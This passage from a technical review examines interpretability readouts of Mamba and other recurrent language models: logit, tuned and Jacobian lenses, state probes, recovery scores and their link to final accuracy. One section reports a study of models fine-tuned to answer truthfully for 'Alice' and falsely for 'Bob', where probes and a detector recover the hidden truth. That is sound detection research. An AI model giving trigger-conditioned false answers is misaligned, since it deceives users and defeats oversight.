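Even a small decoder can pick up the wrong feature, which here is probably the wording of the prompts, as the previous section explained. Leaving the tested prompt out of the averages does not prevent this. When the classifier is tested on "The capital of Peru is", the average for capitals still comes from sentences that differ from it only in the country.

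In Shinde's larger set of prompts, the categories with varied wording still cluster less than the others at later layers. Prompts about physics have a similarity gap of only 0.026 at layer 32, one of the layers where Shinde locates fact retrieval, and prompts about medicine, music and history do not cluster fully at any layer.

This makes the 94% poor evidence of meaning. The model may still have a concept of physics, since the last vectors for physics questions may differ because the answers are very different. The missing test is to compute the averages from prompts in one wording and classify prompts in another.

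### Sentence probes on a frozen Mamba

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, began with an appealing idea. Mamba's state compresses everything read so far, so reading the model at regular intervals might give summaries of sentences for free. They froze a 24-layer Mamba with 130 million parameters and trained a small neural network on vectors that they extracted in three ways:

- Patches: split the text into blocks of 32 tokens and take the output at the last token of each block.
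- Mean pooling: average the outputs over all the tokens.
- Final state: take the raw recurrent state at the end and average the 16 numbers in each channel.

The tasks were sentiment in single sentences (SST-2) and in long film reviews (IMDb), grammatical acceptability (CoLA), paraphrase detection (MRPC) and similarity of meaning (STS-B). CoLA's score is a correlation that is 0 for an uninformative classifier and 1 for a perfect one. For STS-B, Wagh and Singh compared the vectors' cosine similarities with human ratings, without training anything. As a reference, they included RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size that processes text in both directions.

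| Readout | SST-2 | CoLA | MRPC | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, patches | 80.5% | 0.246 | 73.0% | 0.316 |
| Mamba, mean pooling | 84.4% | 0.253 | 71.4% | 0.236 |
| Mamba, final state | 79.0% | 0.000 | 69.9% | 0.281 |
| RoBERTa, mean pooling | 87.7% | 0.475 | 76.6% | 0.650 |

Patches did not consistently beat plain averaging, and on IMDb they scored much lower (73.7% against 87.2%). The SST-2 and IMDb figures each come from a single training run, while those for CoLA and MRPC average three. Wagh and Singh also chose the best checkpoint on the validation data, which somewhat inflates the scores. RoBERTa's lead cannot be attributed to attention, because its training task also differs; Pythia would have been a closer match.

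The probe scored zero on CoLA because it labelled all 1,043 sentences acceptable, including the 322 that are not. Wagh and Singh attribute this to the state vectors, which point in almost the same direction even for unrelated sentences, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. They argue that a probe given nearly the same input every time can only guess the more common class.

Their other results do not fit this explanation well. The final state scores 79.0% on SST-2, where the two classes are about equally common and a constant input would give roughly 50%. The patch vectors on STS-B also have an average similarity of 0.9999, yet patches score 0.246 on CoLA. Vectors less than one degree apart can still differ in informative ways, and subtracting their average before training might expose the differences.

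The collapse could also come from the experimental set-up. Wagh and Singh describe a bias that builds up over 128 tokens, but CoLA sentences are far shorter. If they took the state at the end of a padded input, most of the tokens it had processed were padding. Averaging 16 numbers into one also discards any information in the differences between them, which the model's own C_t can use. The zero score is therefore weak evidence that the state lacks grammatical information. Wagh and Singh did not compare layers, so their scores cannot show at what depth that information appears.

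### In-context learning, layer by layer

In *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) used a decoder to follow in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. The decoder had only two trained parameters, so it could hardly learn a task itself. They trained a 24-layer Mamba and a 12-layer transformer from scratch on regression problems instead of text. Each prompt lists inputs with their outputs, (x_1, y_1, ..., x_k, y_k), and ends with a new input whose output the model has to predict.

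At each layer l, Grazzi and colleagues apply the model's own output decoder g to the intermediate vector z_l, much as the logit lens does, and then adjust the result:

prediction at layer l = a_l · g(z_l) + b_l

They fit the scale a_l and the shift b_l on 10 examples, measure the error on 40 others, and repeat this for 128 tasks.

When the hidden rule is linear, the logarithm of the error falls almost in a straight line with depth in both models, so each layer cuts the error by a similar factor. When the hidden rule is a small neural network, the error also falls fairly gradually after some initial layers. In both cases the decoder's fitted scale is soon close to 1 and its shift close to 0, so the decoder makes little change to its input and the improvement comes from the model.

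For decision trees, by contrast, the error stays high through more than half of the layers in both models and falls only afterwards. The models may solve these tasks late, or they may make progress early in a form that g cannot decode. With only two parameters, g is too simple to distinguish these possibilities.

Grazzi and colleagues take the steady fall in error as strong evidence that Mamba refines its solution iteratively, as transformers seem to. The curves show gradual improvement on linear tasks, but not which algorithm produces it. Mamba's error also falls faster than plain gradient descent's over the same number of steps.

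In one test, Grazzi and colleagues trained Mamba with 40 examples and then gave it 160. Its error was lowest at intermediate layers and rose towards the output. They also tested pretrained Mamba language models on 27 in-context language tasks, but measured only the final accuracy. It is unknown whether language tasks produce the same curves across layers.

### Middle layers against the last

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested how well vectors from every layer of Mamba, Pythia and several other models work as general-purpose summaries of a text, using 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle, in Mamba as well as in the transformers. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), a similar earlier study, also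 found an improvement of at least 2% for a 130-million-parameter Mamba.

Choosing the best of dozens of layers after seeing their scores favours the intermediate layers, because there are many of them and only one last layer. Some of a 2% improvement could therefore be luck. A 16% improvement is hard to explain that way, but Skean and colleagues do not attribute that figure to Mamba.

These results are compatible with a tuned lens that improves all the way to the output. The lens measures how well the next token can be predicted from a layer, while the 32 tasks depend on what the text as a whole is about. A model can lose some information about the whole text in its last layers without getting worse at predicting the next token.

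Skean and colleagues also measured how varied the token vectors within a text are at each layer. They compute a matrix of dot products between the vectors, divide its eigenvalues by their sum to get proportions p_i, and take the entropy:

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy S is 0 for two tokens with identical vectors and log 2 for two perpendicular vectors of equal length. It dips sharply in Pythia's middle layers but stays flatter in Mamba. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as compression that removes irrelevant detail. Mamba's middle layers outperform its last layer without a comparable dip, so this advantage does not require strong compression.

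*Does Representation Matter?* suggests that better compression helps explain why Llama3-8B scores 63.85% and Mamba2-8B scores 26.76%. The comparison cannot support that conclusion because the two models differ in training data as well as architecture.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares probes at several points within each block of Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models. Intermediate layers again gave better results than the last one, and in all but one model the best point to probe was the output of the block's second normalisation. A Mamba-1 block has no second normalisation, so researchers would have to look for its best point elsewhere, with the gate, the convolution and the recurrence as candidates.

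## Reading concepts from the recurrent state

Wang and Reid read the whole recurrent state with the Jacobian lens, which uses the model's derivatives to translate a state into the residual coordinates of the last layer. The final normalisation and the unembedding then turn the result into words. None of the decoders discussed earlier reads the whole state. Wagh and Singh came closest, but they averaged the 16 numbers in each channel into one.

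### Averaging the model's derivatives

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed the lens for the residual stream of transformers to find the words that a vector makes the model more likely to output, either now or later in the text.

A derivative measures how much an output changes per unit of a small change in an input. When the input and output are vectors, the derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian. In the three-token example from the earlier sections, the vector after layer 2 was 0.5 for "of", 0.6 for "France" and 0.8 for "Spain". Layer 3 lowered "of" by 0.3 and doubled "France". Subtracting a constant leaves the derivative at 1, and doubling makes it 2, so the Jacobian multiplies these values by 1, 2 and 1. The result is (0.5, 1.2, 0.8), so the lens's top token is "France", while the logit lens's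 was "Spain".

In a real model the derivatives differ from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average them over a thousand texts. Suppose layer 3 doubles "France" only in questions about capitals, and these make up a tenth of the texts. The average multiplier is then 1.1, "France" scores 0.66, and the lens returns "Spain" again. Averaging is meant to remove the steps the model takes only in one kind of context and keep what the vector tends to make it output in general. The lens should therefore show an intermediate concept rather than the answer the model will derive from it.

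The Jacobian lens roughly did this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a transformer from Anthropic. For a question whose answer is "red", it gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively deeper layers, while a tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers. The Jacobian lens found known intermediate concepts more reliably than the logit lens and the tuned lens in all six sets of test prompts, although it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token.

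Wang and Reid fit the same lens to the residual stream of Mamba models. For a text x, let Z(x) be the sum of the last layer's residual vectors over the text's positions. The lens at layer l is

J_l = average over texts and positions t of ∂Z(x) / ∂h_(l,t)

and its scores are

Jacobian lens scores at layer l = W_U · Norm(J_l h_l)

A change at position t cannot affect earlier tokens, so the derivative covers position t and later positions. Setting J_l to the identity gives the logit lens. The fit uses 1,000 WikiText passages of up to 128 tokens and excludes the first 16 positions and the last one. It uses no labels or answers, so the lens cannot learn a task the way a probe can.

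It does have blind spots. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that its response to a direction v is a product of three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the direction's effect on the last layer, ρ_τ(v) is the share that remains after averaging over later tokens, and ρ_c(v) is the share that remains after averaging over contexts. If a direction raises the score of "Canada" in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, ρ_c is 0 and the lens misses the direction, however much the model uses it.

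Early layers are the most exposed to this. Wang and Reid computed Mamba-2's residual derivatives at one position in each of 200 new passages and compared the matrices. Their average cosine similarity was 0.03 at layer 0, 0.16 at layer 32 and 0.54 at layer 56, so the average for an early layer resembles hardly any of the matrices behind it. (These derivatives cover only the effect on the same position, while the lens also includes later ones.)

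Readings from early layers can still be informative. In an earlier paper, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Wang and Reid gave the transformer Qwen3.6-27B a riddle about a boot-shaped country. A lens spanning 39 layers recovered "Italy", even though the top token at that distance matched the model's final output only 2% of the time. Finding a concept at an early layer is decent evidence that it is there, but not finding it may only mean that the lens failed.

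### Two lenses for the state

Wang and Reid take the derivative of Z(x) with respect to every number in the recurrent state s_t. The contents of a state can reach the last layer by two routes. The layer can output them at the current token, or carry them into the next state and output them later. The full-path lens includes both routes. The readout-only lens, a control, includes only the output at the current token, though it still counts that output's effect on later tokens through the layers above.

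Let r_t be the effect through the current output and g_t the total effect. Starting from the end of the text and working backwards,

g_t = r_t + g_(t+1) A_(t+1)

For the one-number state from the first section, with A = 0.9 and r = 1 at every token, g is 1 at the last token. One token before the last, g is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and two tokens before, it is 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. Far from the end, it approaches 10. With A = 0.5, it would approach only 2. The readout-only lens would assign 1 in both cases, so the full-path lens gives extra weight to the parts of the state that fade slowly.

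Both lenses are fixed matrices, so they can read state contents that the layer is not currently outputting. In the earlier example, when C was 0 at token 11, the state held 0.35 but the layer output 0. A fitted lens depends on the average C over many tokens, so it would still detect the 0.35.

Mamba-3 needs one more step because its state rotates from token to token. Wang and Reid express each state in the current token's rotated coordinates before averaging. Otherwise the same contents would have different coordinates at different tokens, and much of the average could cancel out.

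The residual lens and the state lens both end in the last layer's residual coordinates, so their results can be added. With u_h for the translated residual vector and u_s for the translated state, the two joint readouts are

plain sum = u_h + u_s

normalised sum = u_h / ‖u_h‖ + u_s / ‖u_s‖

The normalised version keeps the longer vector from dominating the shorter one. As a control, Wang and Reid shuffle the state's numbers into a fixed wrong order before applying the lens. The shuffled state has the same size and values, but its values are no longer at the right coordinates for the lens.

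### The recovery score

The test prompts come from Gurnee and colleagues. In each of the six families, the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The families contain 93 multihop prompts (like the Space Needle question), 107 multilingual prompts, 55 on the order of operations in arithmetic, 98 on poetry, 102 on association and 96 on correcting typos. Only single-token concepts qualify, which excludes a few. On Mamba-2, for instance, 394 of the 428 multilingual concepts remain.

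For each concept, Wang and Reid take its best rank in the vocabulary at any layer. The share of concepts with a best rank of k or better is called pass@k. The recovery score is the area under the curve of pass@k against log10 k, from k = 1 to k = 100, divided by 2 so that the maximum is 1. For a single concept with best rank r, up to 100, it is approximately

recovery score ≈ 1 − (log10 r) / 2

A concept that ranks first at some layer scores 1. A best rank of 10 scores about 0.5, a best rank of 30 about 0.26, and a best rank of 100 or worse scores 0. A family's score is an average over prompts, so 0.5 could mean that every concept reached rank 10, or that half of them ranked first and the rest stayed at rank 100 or worse.

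Taking the best rank over all layers favours readouts with more layers. If ranks were random in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and independent from layer to layer, a concept would reach the top 100 in at least one layer about 12% of the time with 63 layers, but only about 5% of the time with 23. This makes it unfair to compare Mamba-2, which has 63 readable layers, with Mamba-3, which has 23. Comparing the residual and state readouts within one Mamba model is fair because both cover the same layers.

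### The state against the residual stream

These are the recovery scores for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2. The state columns use the full-path lens, and the joint columns use the normalised sum.

| Family | Logit lens | Residual lens | State lens | Joint | Shuffled state | Joint with shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 | 0.431 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 | 0.312 |
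| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 | 0.515 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 | 0.092 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 | 0.117 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 | 0.350 |

The state lens scores higher than the residual lens in every family, and shuffling removes most of the state lens's score in all of them except poetry. So the state of a pure recurrent model contains intermediate concepts in a form that maps onto words, and reading only the residual stream misses many of them.

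The size of the state's advantage depends on which lens is used to read the residual stream. On order of operations, the state scores 0.795, while the residual stream scores 0.460 with the Jacobian lens, 0.647 with the logit lens and 0.666 with a tuned lens. The gap is therefore 0.335 with the Jacobian lens but 0.129 with the tuned lens. The logit lens also beats the residual Jacobian lens on multilingual prompts and poetry. On Pythia-2.8B, the Jacobian lens won in all six families, so something about Mamba-2's residual stream seems to suit the Jacobian lens badly.

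Coordinate 2107 of that stream does not explain the weakness, although it is unusually large. Its typical size in the middle of the model is 128 times the median, and it accounts for 12–34% of the residual lens's total size (Frobenius norm). When Wang and Reid deleted it from the lens's output, the scores for multihop, multilingual and order of operations fell by 0.03 to 0.04 rather than rising.

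Adding a shuffled state to the residual readout raises its score in four of the six families (last column of the table), although the shuffled state on its own is nearly unreadable. Perhaps the added noise varies which tokens rank highest from layer to layer, which gives a best-of-63 score more chances to succeed. Whatever the cause, the joint readout has to beat the same readout with a shuffled state, not just the residual lens, to show that the state contributes anything. It does so in all six families, by 0.248 on multihop but only 0.022 on poetry.

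The best evidence that the residual stream and the state complement each other comes from the multihop family, where the joint readout scores 0.679, compared with 0.557 for the state alone and 0.475 for the residual stream alone. In the other families the joint readout scores little higher than the state alone, and on association it scores slightly lower. The gain also depends on normalising, since a plain sum beats the state alone in only two families.

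The results for the other Mamba models point the same way, though less uniformly:

| Model | Layers read | Families where state beats residual | Families where plain sum beats residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 63 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 63 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-3, 1.5B | 23 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Mamba-3, 1.5B, multi-input version | 23 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The counts for the state are slightly inflated because Wang and Reid use whichever state lens scores higher in each family. The counts for the plain sum have the weakness just described, that noise alone can beat the residual lens. With the normalised sum, Mamba-1 scores 0.554 on multihop and 0.801 on order of operations, the latter close to Mamba-2's score. The standard Mamba-3 scores 0.484 and 0.518. Its lower scores may come from its smaller size or fewer layers as easily as from its new recurrence.

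On the hybrid Nemotron-3.5, whose attention store neither lens reads, the plain sum beats the residual lens in four families.

Wang and Reid also checked whether concepts lie along the directions to which both lenses are most sensitive. In Mamba-2, 16 shared directions, out of 2,560 dimensions, account for 55% of the residual lens's squared size and 66% of the state lens's. A joint readout restricted to 16 such directions lost a median of 66% of its recovery score across three models and six families. Removing only those directions changed the scores by between −0.063 and +0.141, and often improved the reading of typos. Most of what the lenses recover therefore lies outside their strongest shared directions, and a large overlap between two lenses is poor evidence that they read the same concepts.

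### At what depth

In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, recovery on multihop, multilingual and arithmetic prompts peaks at an earlier layer in the state than in the residual stream. On typo correction prompts, it often peaks earlier in the residual stream.

The way information reaches the final token plausibly explains the earlier peak in the state. The residual vector at that token contains nothing about the Space Needle until some layer reads it out of its state, which may have held "Seattle" since the word "Needle". The model may therefore have worked out the concept several tokens before, so the earlier peak does not necessarily mean that it needed fewer layers.

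When the input contains a typo, the model can often work out the intended word at the token where the lens is applied. The correction then has to appear in the residual stream before a layer can write it into its state. Consistent with this, Wang and Reid found that reading the state just before the current token's update, instead of just after it, left the overall pattern unchanged in every family except typo correction.

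The state's advantage does not depend on the earliest or latest layers. When Wang and Reid restricted both readouts to the middle half of Mamba-2, layers 16 to 48, the state still scored higher in all six families, including multihop (0.444 to 0.313) and order of operations (0.589 to 0.266). In Mamba-1 and both versions of Mamba-3, it scored higher in every family except typo correction.

The same restriction roughly shows where concepts are most readable. Mamba-2's state score for multilingual prompts falls only from 0.615 to 0.601, so the middle layers alone give nearly the full score. On order of operations, the score drops from 0.795 to 0.589, so many of those values reach their best rank near the bottom or top of the model. Neither result gives an onset layer, which would require finding the first layer at which each concept passes a fixed rank.

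Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, approach depth without looking for any particular concept. Their influence score measures how strongly a token's input to a layer affects that layer's outputs from that token on:

influence of token k = Σ_(j≥k) ‖ ∂y_j / ∂x_k ‖

The calculation runs backwards through the text, much like the one for the full-path lens, but stops at the layer's own output. With A = 0.9 and B = C = 1, a token followed by two others has a score of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

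The score, averaged over tokens, rises steeply with depth. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, it is 43 in the first third of the layers, 190 in the middle third and 283 in the last third. The last third scores 6.7 times as high as the first in that model, 6.3 times in a version trained on different data, and 11.4 times in a 130-million-parameter Mamba. Mabrok and Zafari conclude that the early layers act as simple encoders and that the demanding work happens in the middle and late layers.

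The score is too crude to support that. Doubling every C in a layer doubles its score, so late layers may score higher merely because their values are larger. The score also leaves out the gate and all later layers, and an early layer with a small score can still be decisive if all the later ones build on it. The published algorithm also uses B before the step size Δ scales it, so a token that the layer barely writes to its state can count in full. The concentration in later layers is a real pattern in the models' parameters and activations, but it doesn't show where any concept is located.

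### From token to token

The state lens can also track a concept through a text. Wang and Reid traced "Seattle" in Mamba-2 as the model processed the Space Needle question, which ends in "shares its northern border with".

At the end of "Needle", both the residual lens and the state lens recover "Seattle". In the state of layer 28, "Seattle" then stays in first place at every remaining token in the prompt. In the residual stream, it drops out of the top 100 at every layer over the tokens "its northern border", then returns to first place at the final token, in a layer above 28.

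The ranks alone can't confirm the natural interpretation, which is that the recurrent state carried the city across the gap and a later layer read it out. The model could have stored only the landmark and worked out the city again at the last token. It may also never use the city, since the question is about the state of Washington, and "Seattle" could just be a strong association of "Space Needle".

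A second trace from Wang and Reid suggests that the state does not always hold the concept. Mamba-2 correctly answers 5 when asked for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald. "May" becomes prominent in the residual stream near the end of the prompt, but it does not enter the state lens's top 100 at any layer or token. Perhaps the model computes the month only at the end of the question and passes "May" up through the remaining layers at the same token, so it does not need to store the month for later. The state might also hold it in a form that the lens does not detect.

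Wang and Reid chose both prompts as illustrations, so we can't tell from the traces how common either pattern is. For a broader test, they gave the models lists of 80 words, such as countries, first names, surnames and cities. At each comma, they counted how many of the words read so far were among the state lens's top five tokens in at least one layer. The count can exceed five because different layers can show different words. For one list on Mamba-3, the counts after 20, 40, 60 and 80 words were 6, 6, 5 and 9.

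The averages over the last quarter of the list depended heavily on how many layers Wang and Reid read:

| Model | Words found, some layers | Words found, all 63 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.1 (23 layers) | 6.7 |

Reading more layers can only raise this count, but the increase for Mamba-1 is large because almost all of its readable words were in layers that the first run had skipped. In the partial readings, each generation of Mamba also appeared to retain more words than the one before, but that trend disappeared once layer coverage was the same across models.

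The count also depends on the method. Wang and Reid used a second method, gradient pursuit, which approximates the translated state as a positive combination of up to 25 vocabulary directions, and counted the list words among them. They found 18.7 words in Mamba-1 and 18.6 in Mamba-2. For Mamba-2, too, reading only some of the layers had given a much lower count, 10.1.

The top-five method recovers 5.9 words from Mamba-3's state, 3.1 from Nemotron's, and 2.1 from Pythia's residual stream. Pythia's low count doesn't imply worse memory, because its attention layers can still attend to the list. The recurrent models' counts also don't measure how many words they could recite, because the prompts don't include a recall task.

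It is also unclear how far back in the list the readable words appeared. Wang and Reid kept the counts but not the words, and a state that held only the last half-dozen words would give much the same result as one that held words from the whole list. Some matches may also come from prediction rather than memory. A model partway through a list of cities may predict more cities, so "London" could rank highly whether or not it has already appeared. Recording each word's position, and counting cities and names that were not on the list, would separate these possibilities.

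## How intermediate readouts relate to final accuracy

Wang and Reid's recovery score does not measure whether the model answers correctly. For example, the state lens could find "Seattle" on the Space Needle prompt even if the model then answered "Mexico". Testing whether readable information is correlated with correct answers requires measuring both on the same prompts, as Billa did with the logit lens on Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B.

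### Peak lens accuracy against output accuracy

Output accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model's actual top prediction is the correct answer. The peak is the highest lens accuracy at any layer. Billa gives the peaks as fractions (0.770 for Mamba on sequences), but this section uses percentages for easier comparison.

| Family | Mamba output | Mamba peak | RWKV output | RWKV peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
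| Sequence | 77.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Analogy | 55.0% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Word transformation | 51.5% | 51.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Geography | 49.0% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 71.0% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Billa concludes that the lens's peak accuracy across layers "closely tracks" the model's accuracy. But the lens at the last layer gives the model's output, so the peak can't be lower than the model's accuracy unless the measurement has gone wrong. It is higher only when an earlier layer does better than the last one.

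Six of the eight non-zero pairs are identical, and each of these may be a single quantity measured twice, as the discussion of the final-layer drop suggested. Even if Billa's layer labels are right, only one layer's correction separates the peak from the output, so the two values should be close.

A harder test would take a readout at, say, two thirds of the model's depth and check whether the answer is more readable in prompts that the model later gets right. Lens accuracy can't be used for this if it is zero at that depth, as Billa reports, but the answer's rank or score might work.

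That leaves geography as the only family where the comparison could tell us something.

### Right at layer 21, wrong at the output

Billa lists between 348 and 831 prompts per family, but every figure for Mamba and RWKV is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests 200 prompts per family. The full set of 348 analogy prompts, for example, could not give 55.0%, because 191 correct answers would be 54.9% and 192 would be 55.2%.

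With 200 prompts, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Mamba's gap on geography is 3 prompts (101 against 98), which could easily be chance. RWKV ranks the right answer first on 142 prompts at layer 21 and on 101 at the output, so at least 41 prompts (20.5% of the set) change from right to wrong. The true number is higher if the remaining layers also corrected some wrong answers.

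Chance is a poor explanation for a gap of that size. Even in the least favourable case, where the remaining layers turn 99 right answers wrong and 58 wrong answers right, the 95% interval for the drop is roughly 9 to 32 points. Choosing the best of 24 layers after the fact inflates the gap somewhat, but probably not by enough to produce it. A bigger worry is that the prompts are not independent. Geography mixes several kinds of question, each with its own wording, and errors that the remaining layers introduce on just one wording could account for most of the net loss of 41 answers.

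RWKV's last layers may simply rank "the" or "a" above a place name that ranked first at layer 21. Gemma-2-2B continued Billa's prompt "Big Ben is located in" with "a historic area of London", which counts as wrong if only the first token is scored. If RWKV produces similar completions, its output accuracy of 50.5% understates its factual recall, and its outputs on the 41 prompts are not really errors. Alternatively, the last layers may replace the right country with a wrong one, which would be much more interesting. Listing the tokens that overtake the right answers would show how often each happens.

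An intermediate layer is also more accurate than the output on geography in Gemma, a transformer, so the effect may not have much to do with recurrence. A tuned lens at layer 22 gives the right answer to 69.8% of the geography prompts, compared with 60.1% for the model's output.

### The zeros on arithmetic

Billa takes the lens's zero scores on arithmetic to mean that the model lacks the ability, since its output also scores zero. But both scores depend on matching the same expected token, so a scoring error like the one on Mistral would make both zero even if the model could do the arithmetic.

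The prompt format is another possible cause. The arithmetic prompts end in a space ("2 + 5 = "), whereas the example prompts in the other families end in a word or a comma. Many tokenizers attach a space to whatever follows it, so " 7" in ordinary text is one token. A prompt that ends in a space breaks this pattern, and the model may respond with another space or a line break. Billa scores only that first token. In their own experiments, Wang and Reid accept intermediate concepts with or without a leading space, and when a model's answer begins with whitespace, they also score the next token.

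Other Mamba models contain readable arithmetic. On Wang and Reid's order-of-operations prompts, even the plain logit lens recovered many intermediate values from Mamba-2. The joint readout did so on the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, which has the same architecture as Billa's model and is twice the size. A smaller model may still be unable to add, and ranking an intermediate value highly does not mean a model will give the correct final answer. But Billa's conclusion, "genuinely absent", is too strong for the prompts it rests on. The obvious check is to drop the final space from those prompts and accept either form of the number.

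### Does a correct answer have to be readable first?

Billa also makes the stronger claim that readability through the unembedding "appears to be a necessary condition for correct output". As evidence, Billa splits Gemma's prompts by whether the final output was right and measures lens accuracy in each group at the family's best layer.

| Family | Layer | Lens right, when output is right | Lens right, when output is wrong |
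|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 24 | 91.4% | 0% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 95.4% | 17.2% |
| Word transformation | 24 | 76.2% | 9.9% |
| Analogy | 24 | 62.1% | 3.0% |
| Geography | 25 | 46.6% | 0.9% |

The lens is right far more often when the model's output is right. The association is strong, but if a correct readout were necessary for a correct output, every row of the third column would be 100%. For analogies, on 38% of the prompts that Gemma answers correctly, the lens does not rank the answer first at layer 24, one layer before the end. On these prompts, the model must move the answer to first place in its last layer.

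One could rescue the claim by requiring only that the answer be readable at *some* layer. Then it is true by definition, because the last layer counts and a correct output is readable there. (The geography row reflects the fault in Billa's last-layer measurement, since layer 25 is Gemma's last and the figure should be 100%.)

The last column shows that, conversely, a readable answer does not guarantee a correct output on arithmetic. Gemma gets about 285 of the 831 prompts wrong, and on about 49 of those the right number ranks first at layer 23.

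Billa made this split only for Gemma, a transformer, but we can work out part of it for RWKV on geography from the totals. RWKV gets 99 of the 200 prompts wrong, and its layer 21 readout was right on at least 41 of those. The last column would therefore be at least 41%, more than double the highest value for Gemma. The totals narrow the third column much less, to between 43% and 100%.

### Models trained to answer falsely

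Training a model to give wrong answers is a more direct way to separate what it represents internally from what it outputs. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned eleven copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, each on a different true-or-false task. They trained each copy to output correct labels when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and labels with systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They did the same with BTLM-3b, a transformer whose training data matched Mamba's.

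They then trained linear probes on the residual stream, using only easy questions from Alice's prompts, and tested the probes on hard questions from Bob's. A probe that had only learned to predict the model's output should fail this test, because that output matches Bob's answers.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means the probe's scores match Bob's answers. Averaged over the tasks, six probing methods trained on Alice's prompts scored between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 on the transformer.

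The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. The table compares the Mamba models' output on hard questions with the best of the six methods, which uses the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements.

| Task | Output, Alice | Output, Bob | Probe, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Addition | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Subtraction | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
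| Multiplication | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Capitals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Modular addition | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

If the output scores use the true labels, as the probe scores do, the output is clearly false on only three of the eleven tasks: authors, addition and subtraction. On these, the probe still recovers much of the truth. On capitals, the output agrees with the truth even in Bob's prompts. So the three tasks with false outputs are better evidence than the average over all eleven.

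On multiplication, the probe does oddly well: it does better on Bob's prompts than the model does on Alice's, where the model is supposed to be truthful. The probe may have found a shortcut, such as checking whether the proposed product is about the right size. Linear discriminant analysis scores only 0.51 on the same task, so the result depends heavily on the method used.

The scores of 0.81 and 0.91 are also evidence against the idea that Mamba models in general cannot do arithmetic, though this Mamba is larger and was fine-tuned on exactly these tasks.

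Finding the true answer required examples from a setting where the model was truthful. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth-like direction without using labels, averaged only 0.54 when Paulo and colleagues trained it on all the prompts together. They also built a detector that combines the probe outputs from every layer and flags prompts that look unlike Alice's easy ones. It distinguished Bob's hard prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba, slightly below the transformer's 0.81 to 0.85.

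This probably doesn't extend very far to ordinary mistakes. A model that must give Alice the truth and Bob a distorted version of it benefits from computing the truth in both cases. But a model that never learned who wrote a book has no hidden answer for a probe to find. RWKV's geography prompts are closer to ordinary mistakes.

### Two-hop questions

On two-hop questions such as the Space Needle one, the model may find the intermediate concept but fail at the second step. Wang and Reid counted how many of 90 such questions each model answers correctly without any intervention. The recovery scores come from a different set of 93 prompts and use the normalised joint readout for the Mamba models and the residual Jacobian lens for Pythia.

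| Model | Correct answers | Recovery, multihop |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 20 of 90 | 0.554 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 25 of 90 | 0.679 |
| Mamba-3, 1.5B | 27 of 90 | 0.484 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 19 of 90 | 0.470 |

Mamba-2 answers 28% of the questions. Its recovery score of 0.679 is not a percentage of concepts found, but it does set a minimum. Concepts that stay outside the top 100 add nothing to it, so at least 68% of them must get inside at some layer. (Strictly, this is an average over prompts, some of which have more than one concept.)

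These results are consistent with Mamba-2 often working out the intermediate concept and then failing to use it, but they do not establish this. The two sets of prompts may differ in difficulty, and a rank of 80 at one of 63 layers is weak evidence that the model has worked out the concept. As with "Seattle", the concept may also be readable only because the prompt's words suggest it. Some failures concern the form of the output, since the models' wrong first tokens include line breaks, punctuation and function words.

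Across models, better recovery does not go with more correct answers. Of the three Mamba models, Mamba-3 has the lowest recovery and the most correct answers. But with 90 questions, the 95% interval for Mamba-2's accuracy runs from about 20% to 38%, which includes the accuracies of all four models. Having fewer layers to read also lowers Mamba-3's recovery. A more informative comparison would measure recovery and correctness on the same questions within one model, to test whether the intermediate concept ranks higher when the model answers correctly.

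### When retrieval fails

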